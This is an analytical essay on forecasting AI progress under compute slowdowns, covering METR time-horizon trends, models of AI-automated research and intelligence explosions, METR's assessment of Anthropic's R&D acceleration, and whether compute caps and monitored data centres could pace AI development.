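AI labs got through the shortages of 2026 by rationing their services, leasing chips from competitors and paying more. If compute growth slowed for many years, they would find it harder to adapt. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimated that such a slowdown could delay some milestones by four to seven years.

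The forecast measures progress by the time horizon, a metric from the evaluation organisation METR. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR times skilled people on software tasks, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. It indicates how difficult a task the agent can do, not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

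### Why halving compute growth halves progress

The model makes two assumptions:

time horizon = F(algorithmic efficiency × training compute)
growth rate of efficiency ∝ efficiency^(−β) × (experimental compute)^λ

Under the first, an agent's time horizon depends only on effective training compute. Under the second, labs find better algorithms by running experiments. The parameter λ determines how much running more experiments helps, and β determines how quickly new ideas become harder to find as methods improve.

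Suppose F is a power law with exponent γ, so doubling effective compute always multiplies the time horizon by 2^γ. If we measure growth in doublings per year:

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of efficiency)

Efficiency growth settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If efficiency grows faster than that, new ideas get harder to find faster than the extra experiments can offset, so efficiency growth slows. If it grows more slowly, the extra experiments more than offset the rising difficulty, and efficiency growth speeds up. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that this adjustment takes only months.

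If training and experimental compute both grow as fast as a lab's total research compute, then:

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

The terms before "growth of research compute" are constant, so halving compute growth also halves time-horizon growth. If the time horizon had been doubling every seven months, it would then double every 14 months.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and cite an earlier estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, each doubling of research compute produces roughly 0.89 doublings of the time horizon, and nearly half of this comes from better algorithms. This fits OpenAI's history fairly well, since its research compute and time horizon grew at almost the same rate from 2018 to 2025.

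Compute and the time horizon have both grown steadily, so their past trends can't show what happens to the time horizon when compute growth slows. OpenAI's staff also grew steadily, by about 1.6-fold a year, and a forecaster could have fitted the time horizon to staff numbers instead. The prediction of a slowdown therefore depends on the assumption that compute drives algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues also tested a version of their model in which algorithmic progress depends on researchers as well as compute. With staff still growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

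### The test on Llama and Qwen models

If F is a power law, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for models that use the same algorithms. The line should have the same slope for every set of algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because each family includes models of several sizes trained in much the same way. They measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does, and inferred the Qwen models' time horizons from other benchmarks.

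Across 30 data points, a single slope explained most of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark (R² = 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit). The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained Llama models of all sizes on the same text, which left the largest with too little data for their size. Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this by using the smallest amount of compute that could have produced the same prediction error, which raised R² to 0.949.

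They don't consider this decisive, because it covers only two families and the curve may still flatten at the top. Other models of AI progress could also predict a straight line. The test also doesn't address the second assumption. Because it holds algorithms fixed, it can't show whether a lab with fewer experiments would find fewer improvements.

The fitted slope also suggests that past algorithmic progress, including post-training, raised efficiency roughly 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of about 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

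### The forecast

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, as The Information reported them, and assumed that each dollar would keep buying more compute at the historical rate. On these figures, compute grows at about its past pace until 2028 and then slows. They compared the result with a simple continuation of the seven-month trend:

| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
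| One-week tasks at 50% success | about 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% success | about 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% success | about 7 years |

Later milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows. If growth halves at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the end of 2028 arrives one year late, and one due at the end of 2030 arrives three years late. Agents reach 80% success on tasks of a given length later than they reach 50%, so the slowdown delays the 80% milestone more.

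The delays also grow if extra compute brings diminishing returns, as the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data might suggest. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the projected delay before AI can complete one-week tasks with 50% success rose from two years to seven.

### What has happened since

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold on the old trend. The best public models had reached time horizons of 27 hours, up from about an hour in March 2025.

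Signs of this acceleration had already made the assumption of constant growth doubtful before the forecast came out. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) calculated doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

OpenAI's measurements of its own research also suggest faster progress. In October, agents completed an estimated 35% of research tasks lasting four to eight hours, up from 13% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). If the time horizon had doubled once in those seven months, as on the old trend, the October figure would have been about 23%, the share of tasks half as long that agents completed in March.

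Progress towards reliable agents looks slower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 critique, calculates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on research tasks of about 16 minutes, while forecasts based on benchmarks imply tasks about 33 times as long. It also finds that this 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts predict. The forecast's longest delay was for tasks at 80% success, so the faster growth in METR's 50% horizon may not bring that milestone forward by as much.

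### Does this refute the proportional rule?

OpenAI's research compute and time horizon used to grow at about the same rate, so the rule implies research compute should now be growing about tenfold a year. But global sales of AI computing power have grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose 1.8-fold in 2025, which falls well short of tenfold even if each dollar bought twice as much compute as the year before.

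These figures fit the rule poorly, but they don't measure exactly what it describes. A lab can increase its research compute faster than global sales by buying a larger share of the world's chips or moving chips from customers to researchers. METR also tracks the best public models from any lab, while Whitfill and colleagues fitted their model to OpenAI alone. Another lab could have increased its research compute tenfold in a year without a matching rise in OpenAI's budget or world sales. It couldn't sustain that growth for long, though, as Epoch AI's projection of the leading labs' share of compute showed.

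Labs also moved compute into reinforcement learning, which the model doesn't distinguish from other training. Suppose a lab's training compute quadruples in a year while reinforcement learning rises from 1% of it to 10%. Its compute for reinforcement learning then grows 40-fold. If this brings larger gains than more pre-training would, the time horizon can grow faster even if the growth of total compute doesn't speed up. But the share can rise at most another tenfold, to 100%, and then compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total.

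*METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, used this explanation to predict that growth would start to slow in 2026 and return to the old rate in 2027. METR's November figure shows no such slowdown, although a trend fitted to many models would be slow to reveal one. Recent gains do fit the explanation. Epoch AI found that the acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can easily check answers and reward correct ones. Models did worse on tasks that require more judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

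Changes to METR's tasks make comparisons over time harder, but they probably don't explain the faster growth. METR's earlier tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so the November update added much longer tasks. When METR (2026) changed its task set in January, the long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for more uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, far too little to explain a drop from seven months to 3.6. But METR may have timed stronger professionals on the harder tasks, and the reanalysis could not test whether that affects the trend.

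The time horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans could make them 2.3 times too high or too low. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, calculated that the old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Given the possible error, 27 hours isn't much higher, so that figure alone is weak evidence of acceleration.

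Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model also leaves out research done by AI, which could speed up algorithmic progress without more compute. Their assumption that experimental compute is the only bottleneck rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep improving AI software without more hardware. They say the forecast would hold only until such a process began.

The test is also incomplete because the modelled slowdown hasn't happened. On OpenAI's projections, compute growth stays near its old rate until 2028. The evidence from 2026 shows that progress can speed up without a matching acceleration in global chip supply, but not that it would continue at the same pace if a lab's research compute grew more slowly.

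### What a forecaster should keep

The forecast's dates are probably outdated. If a week means 40 working hours, the length of tasks that models can complete with 50% success is only about half a doubling short of one week. At the current rate, models will reach one-week tasks in about two months, long before the projected slowdown.

The proportional rule is still useful for estimating how much a slowdown would matter, provided the forecaster starts from current data. The table shows how long it would take to get from a 27-hour time horizon to one month, or about 170 working hours:

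| Current doubling time | Compute growth unchanged | Compute growth halved |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | about 10 months | about 19 months |
| 7 months, if the recent boost ends | about 19 months | about 37 months |

Even in the slowest case, AI models reach one-month tasks around the end of 2029, rather than in 2033. If labs can sustain the 3.6-month rate, halving compute growth would delay this milestone by only about nine months and return progress to roughly its pace before 2024. These estimates assume that the slowdown starts now and affects algorithmic progress as strongly as it does in the model. If AI systems can do much of the research without extra experiments, the delays would be shorter.

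A forecaster should also track training and experimental compute separately, because a lab could cut experiments to protect its largest training run, and total compute would not show this.

To test the model properly, researchers would need several years of data on how many operations individual labs used for pre-training, reinforcement learning and experiments. They would also need to know how much compute AI agents use for research, and how much algorithmic efficiency improved at a fixed scale. Comparing labs would help most if their research compute grew at different rates, because researchers could then see whether algorithmic progress slowed where compute growth did.

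Some of these data exist, but few are public. Anthropic gave METR figures on training compute, algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. OpenAI has published how its pre-trained models' prediction error fell over time and asked other labs to do the same, the newsletter *AI #196* reports. Without knowing how much compute each model used in training, outsiders can't tell how much of that improvement came from better methods and how much from larger training runs.

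## Anthropic in 2026: faster progress without faster growth in training compute

Whitfill and colleagues assumed that a lab can find better algorithms faster only by running more experiments, which takes more compute. AI systems that do research might get around this limit. The best evidence so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

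### How METR measured the speed-up

METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse the data.

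METR tracked progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, so one year brought about as much progress as the previous two. Other ways of estimating the speed-up give different figures:

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
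| AECI, including unreleased models | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| The same, under other analysis choices | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4× |
| Anthropic's own figure, published with its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7× |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2× (1.3× or 3× would not surprise it) |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Someone who looked only at public models could reasonably conclude that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace.

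METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its progress since then. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

The index may also overstate the speed-up because it covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and because Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration across the industry, around the time reasoning models arrived. On three of its four measures, the data best fit separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with the reasoning trend two to three times as steep. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, before reasoning models arrived, so the switch to them could explain part of the difference.

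METR's estimate may also be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes understated how much models improved in real use.

### How much came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8 and other causes added 0.2. Without AI's help, Anthropic would then be improving its models 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI multiplies the pace by about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2). METR stresses that the 80% figure is very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

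Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the company by the same amount.

The two figures are compatible if AI speeds up only some of the work. For example, if it makes 55% of research 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged:

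overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12) ≈ 2

The remaining 45% could include choosing what to test or waiting for experiments to finish. Kwa, a researcher at METR, considers a similar bottleneck in a personal model of Anthropic's research. If work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a limit. Others at METR disagree with the model's assumptions and conclusion.

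Outsiders cannot check most of this because of Anthropic's redactions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a reply that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, but accepted that they make METR's work harder to verify. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and added that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

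### What this means for compute limits

METR's finding doesn't show that Anthropic could have made the same progress with less compute, and it covers only training compute. AI agents run on inference compute, and their experiments need experimental compute. Anthropic had plenty of new money for both. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts its revenue growth at about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI. If Anthropic sped up its progress by running many more AI agents, that progress still depended on compute, used in a new way.

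METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it is not confident in the conclusion. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A lab that keeps getting more chips may not hit a limit that would stop a lab whose supply had levelled off.

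### Can labour replace experiments?

If a lab gets ten times as many good researchers but no more chips for experiments, the researchers could design each experiment more carefully and discard weak ideas earlier, or they might mostly wait for time on the same hardware. Which happens depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this into a model of algorithmic progress:

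rate of improvement = constant × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, and F is the research effort that compute and labour produce together. The parameter φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect the next ones. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. If λ is below 1, researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work.

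Research effort depends on the elasticity, σ:

F = (γ × compute^ρ + (1 − γ) × labour^ρ)^(1 ÷ ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here γ is the weight on compute. The table shows how much F grows when labour increases and compute stays fixed, if the two have equal weight and start at the same level:

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 35× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× |
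| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough labour can raise research effort without limit. Extra labour soon stops helping if the elasticity is below 1, because the two are then complements. At 0.5, even infinitely many researchers could only double the lab's research effort.

Whitfill and Wu then work out under what conditions progress would keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips and people. They assume AI can fully replace human researchers. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to run each AI researcher, so the number a lab can run on its chips grows in proportion to A.

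| Elasticity | Condition for self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ) × λ > 1 |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |

Suppose φ is 0.5 and λ is 0.7. If labour can replace compute, doubling A eventually doubles research effort too, and the growth rate of A is multiplied by 2^(0.5 + 0.7 − 1), or about 1.15. Progress gets about 15% faster with each doubling. If labour and compute are complements, research effort reaches a ceiling however many AI researchers the lab has. The growth rate is then multiplied by 2^(0.5 − 1), or about 0.71, so progress gets about 29% slower with each doubling.

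If the elasticity is below 1, runaway progress is possible only if φ is above 1. But with φ above 1, a fixed team of human researchers could also make ever faster progress without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

### Why the two estimates disagree

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, from spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their model, when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising lab uses σ% more compute per researcher. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and compute per researcher rose even faster. This gave an estimate of 2.58 for σ, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

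But researchers may need experiments close to the size of frontier models, and those models kept growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run:

number of experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute

The factor x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If a run one-thousandth the size of a frontier run is just as informative, x is 1,000. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements.

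The two versions can give very different elasticities for the same behaviour. Suppose compute becomes 10 times cheaper relative to wages while frontier training runs come to use 100 times as much of it. A lab that still runs the same number of near-frontier experiments per researcher then uses 100 times as much research compute per researcher. In the first version, this is a strong response to a tenfold fall in price, with an elasticity of 2. In the second, each experiment has become 10 times more expensive relative to wages, but the lab runs as many per researcher as before, so the elasticity is 0.

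The data cannot show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. The headcounts include staff who don't do research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

The biggest weakness is the data on research compute. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for most labs and years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction doesn't matter if it stayed constant, but a changing fraction could make both estimates wrong. The assumption also probably pushes the second estimate towards zero, because it makes training compute explain every change in research compute and leaves prices to explain only changes in headcount.

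The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 (standard error 0.67) with data from 2020 onwards. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, it fell to 0.89, slightly on the complements side of 1. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but the dispute is over whether the elasticity is above or below 1.

The answer probably also varies by type of research. Work on training data is closer to the first version because researchers can test it in small runs, while work on methods that show their value only at scale is closer to the second.

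The second version also implies that a chip shortage need not slow algorithmic progress, even though complementarity limits what a lab can gain by adding researchers. If a lab halves both its research compute and the size of its training runs, it can still run the same number of near-frontier experiments. Its models will be smaller, but its algorithms should improve as fast as before.

### Getting more from each experiment

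AI could also weaken the experimental bottleneck by raising x. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, but a better researcher can learn more from the same compute by choosing more informative experiments and drawing better conclusions from them.

For example, suppose an AI learns twice as much as a human expert from the same experimental compute. A lab that lost half its experimental compute could then learn as much as before by letting the AI choose the experiments.

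A one-time gain of this kind would not determine whether progress keeps accelerating, since Whitfill and Wu point out that the conditions are the same for any fixed value of x. But if x kept growing in proportion to A, the number of useful experiments would keep pace with the number of AI researchers, and neither would be a bottleneck. Progress would then keep accelerating if φ + λ > 1, even with an elasticity near zero.

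This must have some limit, since even a perfect researcher needs some experiments to find out which ideas work. Results from well-chosen small experiments also may not hold in a model thousands of times larger. And a lab with plenty of chips could use the same AI, so better experiments may not help a lab with fewer chips catch up.

### When AI does only part of the research

Whitfill and Wu assume that AI has fully replaced human researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, instead models a lab where AI can do a growing share of the tasks but never all of them. Progress feeds back into research because more capable AI can do more kinds of task, and more efficient AI gives the lab more labour from the same inference compute.

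The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of 0.61, so tasks that only people can do hold back the rest. The table applies Tadepalli's formula to some illustrative cases. It shows a lab's research capacity as a multiple of what its human researchers could do alone:

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times human labour | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3× | 5.5× | 5.9× |
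| 90% | 11× | 68× | 366× |

If AI can do half of a lab's research tasks, a tenfold increase in AI labour, from 10 to 100 times human labour, adds less than 30% to research capacity. If AI labour is only 10 times human labour, raising AI's share of tasks beyond 90% adds almost nothing, because the lab has too little AI labour to spread over the tasks. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough.

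Tadepalli measures each with a ratio. A ratio above 1 means that doubling cumulative research effort more than pays for the next doubling. For efficiency:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research staff
= 0.92 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.07

These are continuous growth rates, so 0.92 means about 2.5-fold a year and 0.86 about 2.4-fold. For capability, the calculation starts from METR's time horizon:

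capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) ÷ (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

The 1.93 is the growth rate of the time horizon, and 0.46 is the share of that growth from better software rather than more compute. The 1.31 describes how work is spread over tasks of different lengths, so each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The 0.39 is 1 minus the elasticity. With unrounded inputs, Tadepalli gets 3.45.

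Both ratios are above 1, but the efficiency ratio is only slightly above it. In 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs within plausible ranges, the median capability return was lower, at 2.01. Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns that this 49% isn't the probability of self-sustaining acceleration, because the ranges reflect only the spread of weak and partly outdated estimates.

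Efficiency was the lower ratio in 80% of simulations, so the result depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. Acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli combined four estimates of this rate. The table shows the ratio that each would imply alone:

| Source of the estimate | Efficiency growth per year | Implied efficiency returns |
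|---|---|---|
| Price of running open models | 3.2× | 1.36 |
| Pre-training of language models | 2.7× | 1.15 |
| Image classification | 2.5× | 1.07 |
| MIT study, gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1× | 0.10 |

The last row has little influence on the average but may matter more than that suggests, because the simulations hold compute fixed, and a lab with fixed compute cannot get gains that appear only in larger training runs. The rate from the NanoGPT speedrun, about 1.6-fold a year at a fixed scale, would give efficiency returns of 0.55, also too low for acceleration. However, both figures describe training, while the number of AI researchers a lab can run depends on inference efficiency. The first row measures inference efficiency more directly, though only from a few open models over a short period.

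Tadepalli's model also leaves out training compute and experimental compute. If AI researchers had to wait for experiments, acceleration would be harder than the 49% suggests. Superhuman research taste would make acceleration easier, but the model leaves that out too, counting an AI that is better than any human at choosing research directions only as a more efficient worker.

### Why automation could make compute matter more

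A chip shortage limits how many experiments human researchers can run. Once AI does the research, a shortage also reduces the number of researchers, because they run on chips. Greenblatt estimates that cutting compute fivefold would slow algorithmic progress about twofold with human researchers and about 3.5-fold with AI researchers.

Whitfill and Wu's first version can show why. With λ at 0.78 and equal weight on compute and labour, a fivefold cut slows progress by these factors:

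| Elasticity | Human researchers | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.6× | 3.5× |
| 1 | 1.9× | 3.5× |
| 0.5 | 2.4× | 3.5× |
| 0 | 3.5× | 3.5× |

This value of λ reproduces Greenblatt's figure for AI researchers, since 5^0.78 is about 3.5. His figure for human researchers then corresponds to an elasticity between 0.5 and 1, although he may have reached both estimates differently.

When a lab's researchers are human, the harm from a cut in compute depends on how easily their labour can substitute for lost experiments. This elasticity makes no difference if the researchers are AIs, because the cut reduces labour and experiments by the same proportion. The more easily labour can replace compute, the more protection a lab therefore loses when it switches from human to AI researchers.

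Automation could still help a lab that is short of compute. If it doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, efficiency would grow 9-fold a year instead of 3-fold. After a fivefold cut in compute, the automated lab's efficiency would grow about 1.9-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for a lab with human researchers and the same cut, so the shortage would remove most of the benefit of automation.

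A real lab would probably lose less than this, because it would keep its human researchers and could move chips from serving customers to research. It could also choose how to divide the remaining chips between AI researchers and their experiments. Greenblatt's estimates are rough guesses. He had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's central estimate for Anthropic.

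The effect on competition could be large. A lab with a fifth of its rival's compute would find better algorithms half as fast if both relied on people, but less than a third as fast if both relied on AI. Downloading a strong open-weight model wouldn't close this gap, because the lab could run only as many copies as its chips allowed.

Anthropic hasn't reached that stage. Its staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw signs that AI will soon do more on its own. Benjamin Todd, extrapolating from Anthropic's internal data, expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and thinks nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. If that happens, a chip shortage in 2028 would slow research considerably more than one of the same size in 2024.

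## Compute caps and pacing proposals: whether limits buy safety

If a shortage of compute can slow AI research, governments could also slow it on purpose. One way is a compute cap, which limits how many operations an actor may perform or how much hardware it may hold. Supporters hope slower progress would give safety work time to catch up. But a cap and a shortage may affect safety differently even if they slow progress by the same amount.

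A shortage mostly binds developers who can't outbid the others, which in 2026 meant startups more than frontier labs. A cap can bind the largest developers and leave everyone else alone. (Export controls are deliberate too, but they bind only developers in rival countries.)

Labs can also prepare for a cap with a start date, whereas chip rents in 2026 rose and fell within weeks. But advance notice gives labs a reason to start large training runs early.

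A chip shortage ends when manufacturers build enough factories, whether or not safety research is ready, whereas a government can keep a compute cap in place until labs meet safety conditions. A later government might still lift the cap suddenly.

### Time, visibility and a small number of labs

The main argument for slowing down is that it gives labs more time to make models safe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Amodei thinks researchers can already learn a great deal from current models. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he wants labs to use the time to run their operations more carefully, improve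 alignment, learn to see what happens inside models, and test them better.

How much slowing AI capabilities helps depends on whether safety research slows too. Suppose dangerous capabilities are three years away and the safety work needs four. If capabilities advance at two-thirds of their current pace, they arrive after 4.5 years, and safety work at its current pace finishes in time. But if half the pace of safety work comes from using better AI models, that half also falls to two-thirds. The work then takes 4.8 years and still finishes late, though the gap shrinks from a year to about four months.

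A slowdown of a year or two may also be far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, does not expect anyone to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence within a year or two.

Another argument is that inspectors can find large AI sites, which show up in satellite images. Barnett (2026), a researcher at MIRI, points out in *The Closing Window* that most AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, and describes how an international agreement could use this. Governments would ban training above a compute threshold, move every large cluster of chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, and check one another's compliance. People could keep using existing models.

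A country could evade a compute cap by hiding chips in military sites or buying smuggled ones, and even a small share of the world's chips might be enough for a large training run. Scarcity may also make training harder to detect, because labs that are short of chips or power learn to train with less hardware and to spread runs over several sites.

Compute limits might also keep the number of frontier developers small, which would make an agreement easier to negotiate. But a few labs can still race each other. If scarcity drives out smaller competitors, the remaining labs also gain political influence, and Barnett expects AI companies to use such influence against restraint.

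### What a compute cap would have blocked

A cap on compute would directly limit the size of training runs. Whether it would also slow the search for better algorithms is less clear. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. For each one, Barnett went back to the original paper and estimated the total compute of the experiments and the speed of the hardware. Some examples:

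| Innovation | Year | Compute used in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split text into tokens | 2015 | 9 × 10^18 FLOP |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 FLOP |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6 × 10^20 FLOP |
| Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data | 2022 | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Multi-head latent attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP |

If a cap had limited researchers to the roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP that OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, they could still have developed about half of the 36 innovations. A limit of eight H100 chips would also have allowed about half. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

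A cap at GPT-2's level would have blocked only a quarter of the innovations from before 2024, but all eight from 2024. Nine of the innovations needed almost no compute, mostly because they perform the same calculation more efficiently and can therefore be tested without a full training run. Among the rest, the compute used grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval: 1.9-fold to 3.4-fold).

If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will use about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s, again excluding those that need almost no compute. Barnett thinks caps at those levels could slow progress, although they would still be 10 to 100 times below the compute used in frontier training runs in 2025. But the trend may exist partly because labs with more chips run larger experiments than they need to. Under a cap, researchers could test at smaller scales and abandon weak ideas sooner.

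The result for eight H100s is weaker evidence. Barnett has hardware figures for only 23 of the innovations, none of them from 2024. Nine of the 23 needed more than eight H100s, but seven of those nine are methods for spreading training over many chips, which a lab with eight chips would have little use for. A lab under a hardware cap can also run its experiments for longer. At 30% of their peak speed, eight H100s perform about 8 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, or about 40 times GPT-2's training compute.

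### What the inventory misses

Papers mostly report the experiments that worked, so the inventory leaves out failures. If every innovation had actually used ten times the reported compute, the number that fit under the GPT-2 cap would fall from 21 to 15 of the 36. That is a fairly small change for a tenfold error, because the innovations differ so much in the compute they used.

The inventory also leaves out secret methods from closed labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and those methods may need larger experiments. It doesn't cover post-training, which has produced much of the recent progress.

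A more serious problem is that the original paper often reports tests of an idea only on small models, and other researchers later use far more compute to show that it works in large ones. Barnett chose innovations that had already passed these larger tests. Under a worldwide cap, nobody could have run them, and developers might have overlooked some of these methods or had less reason to trust them.

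The difference between discovering an innovation and benefiting from it helps reconcile the inventory with the MIT finding that most past efficiency gains grew with scale. The Transformer took little compute to discover, so a compute cap at GPT-2's level would have allowed it. But in the MIT experiments, its advantage over the older design shrank about 2.4-fold for each tenfold cut in compute, so a capped lab could have invented the Transformer without getting most of the benefit. The same cap would have blocked the experiments behind the Chinchilla rule, the other large scale-dependent gain.

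Counting innovations therefore understates how much a cap would slow capabilities. The count may better indicate how many new methods would be available to a lab that ignored the cap, or to everyone once it ended.

### How a training threshold wears out

Better algorithms also weaken a cap over time. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. The time for it to fall a hundredfold is:

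time in years = log(100) ÷ log(annual reduction)

| Annual reduction | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|
| 2.1× (the MIT estimate for pre-training) | 6.2 years |
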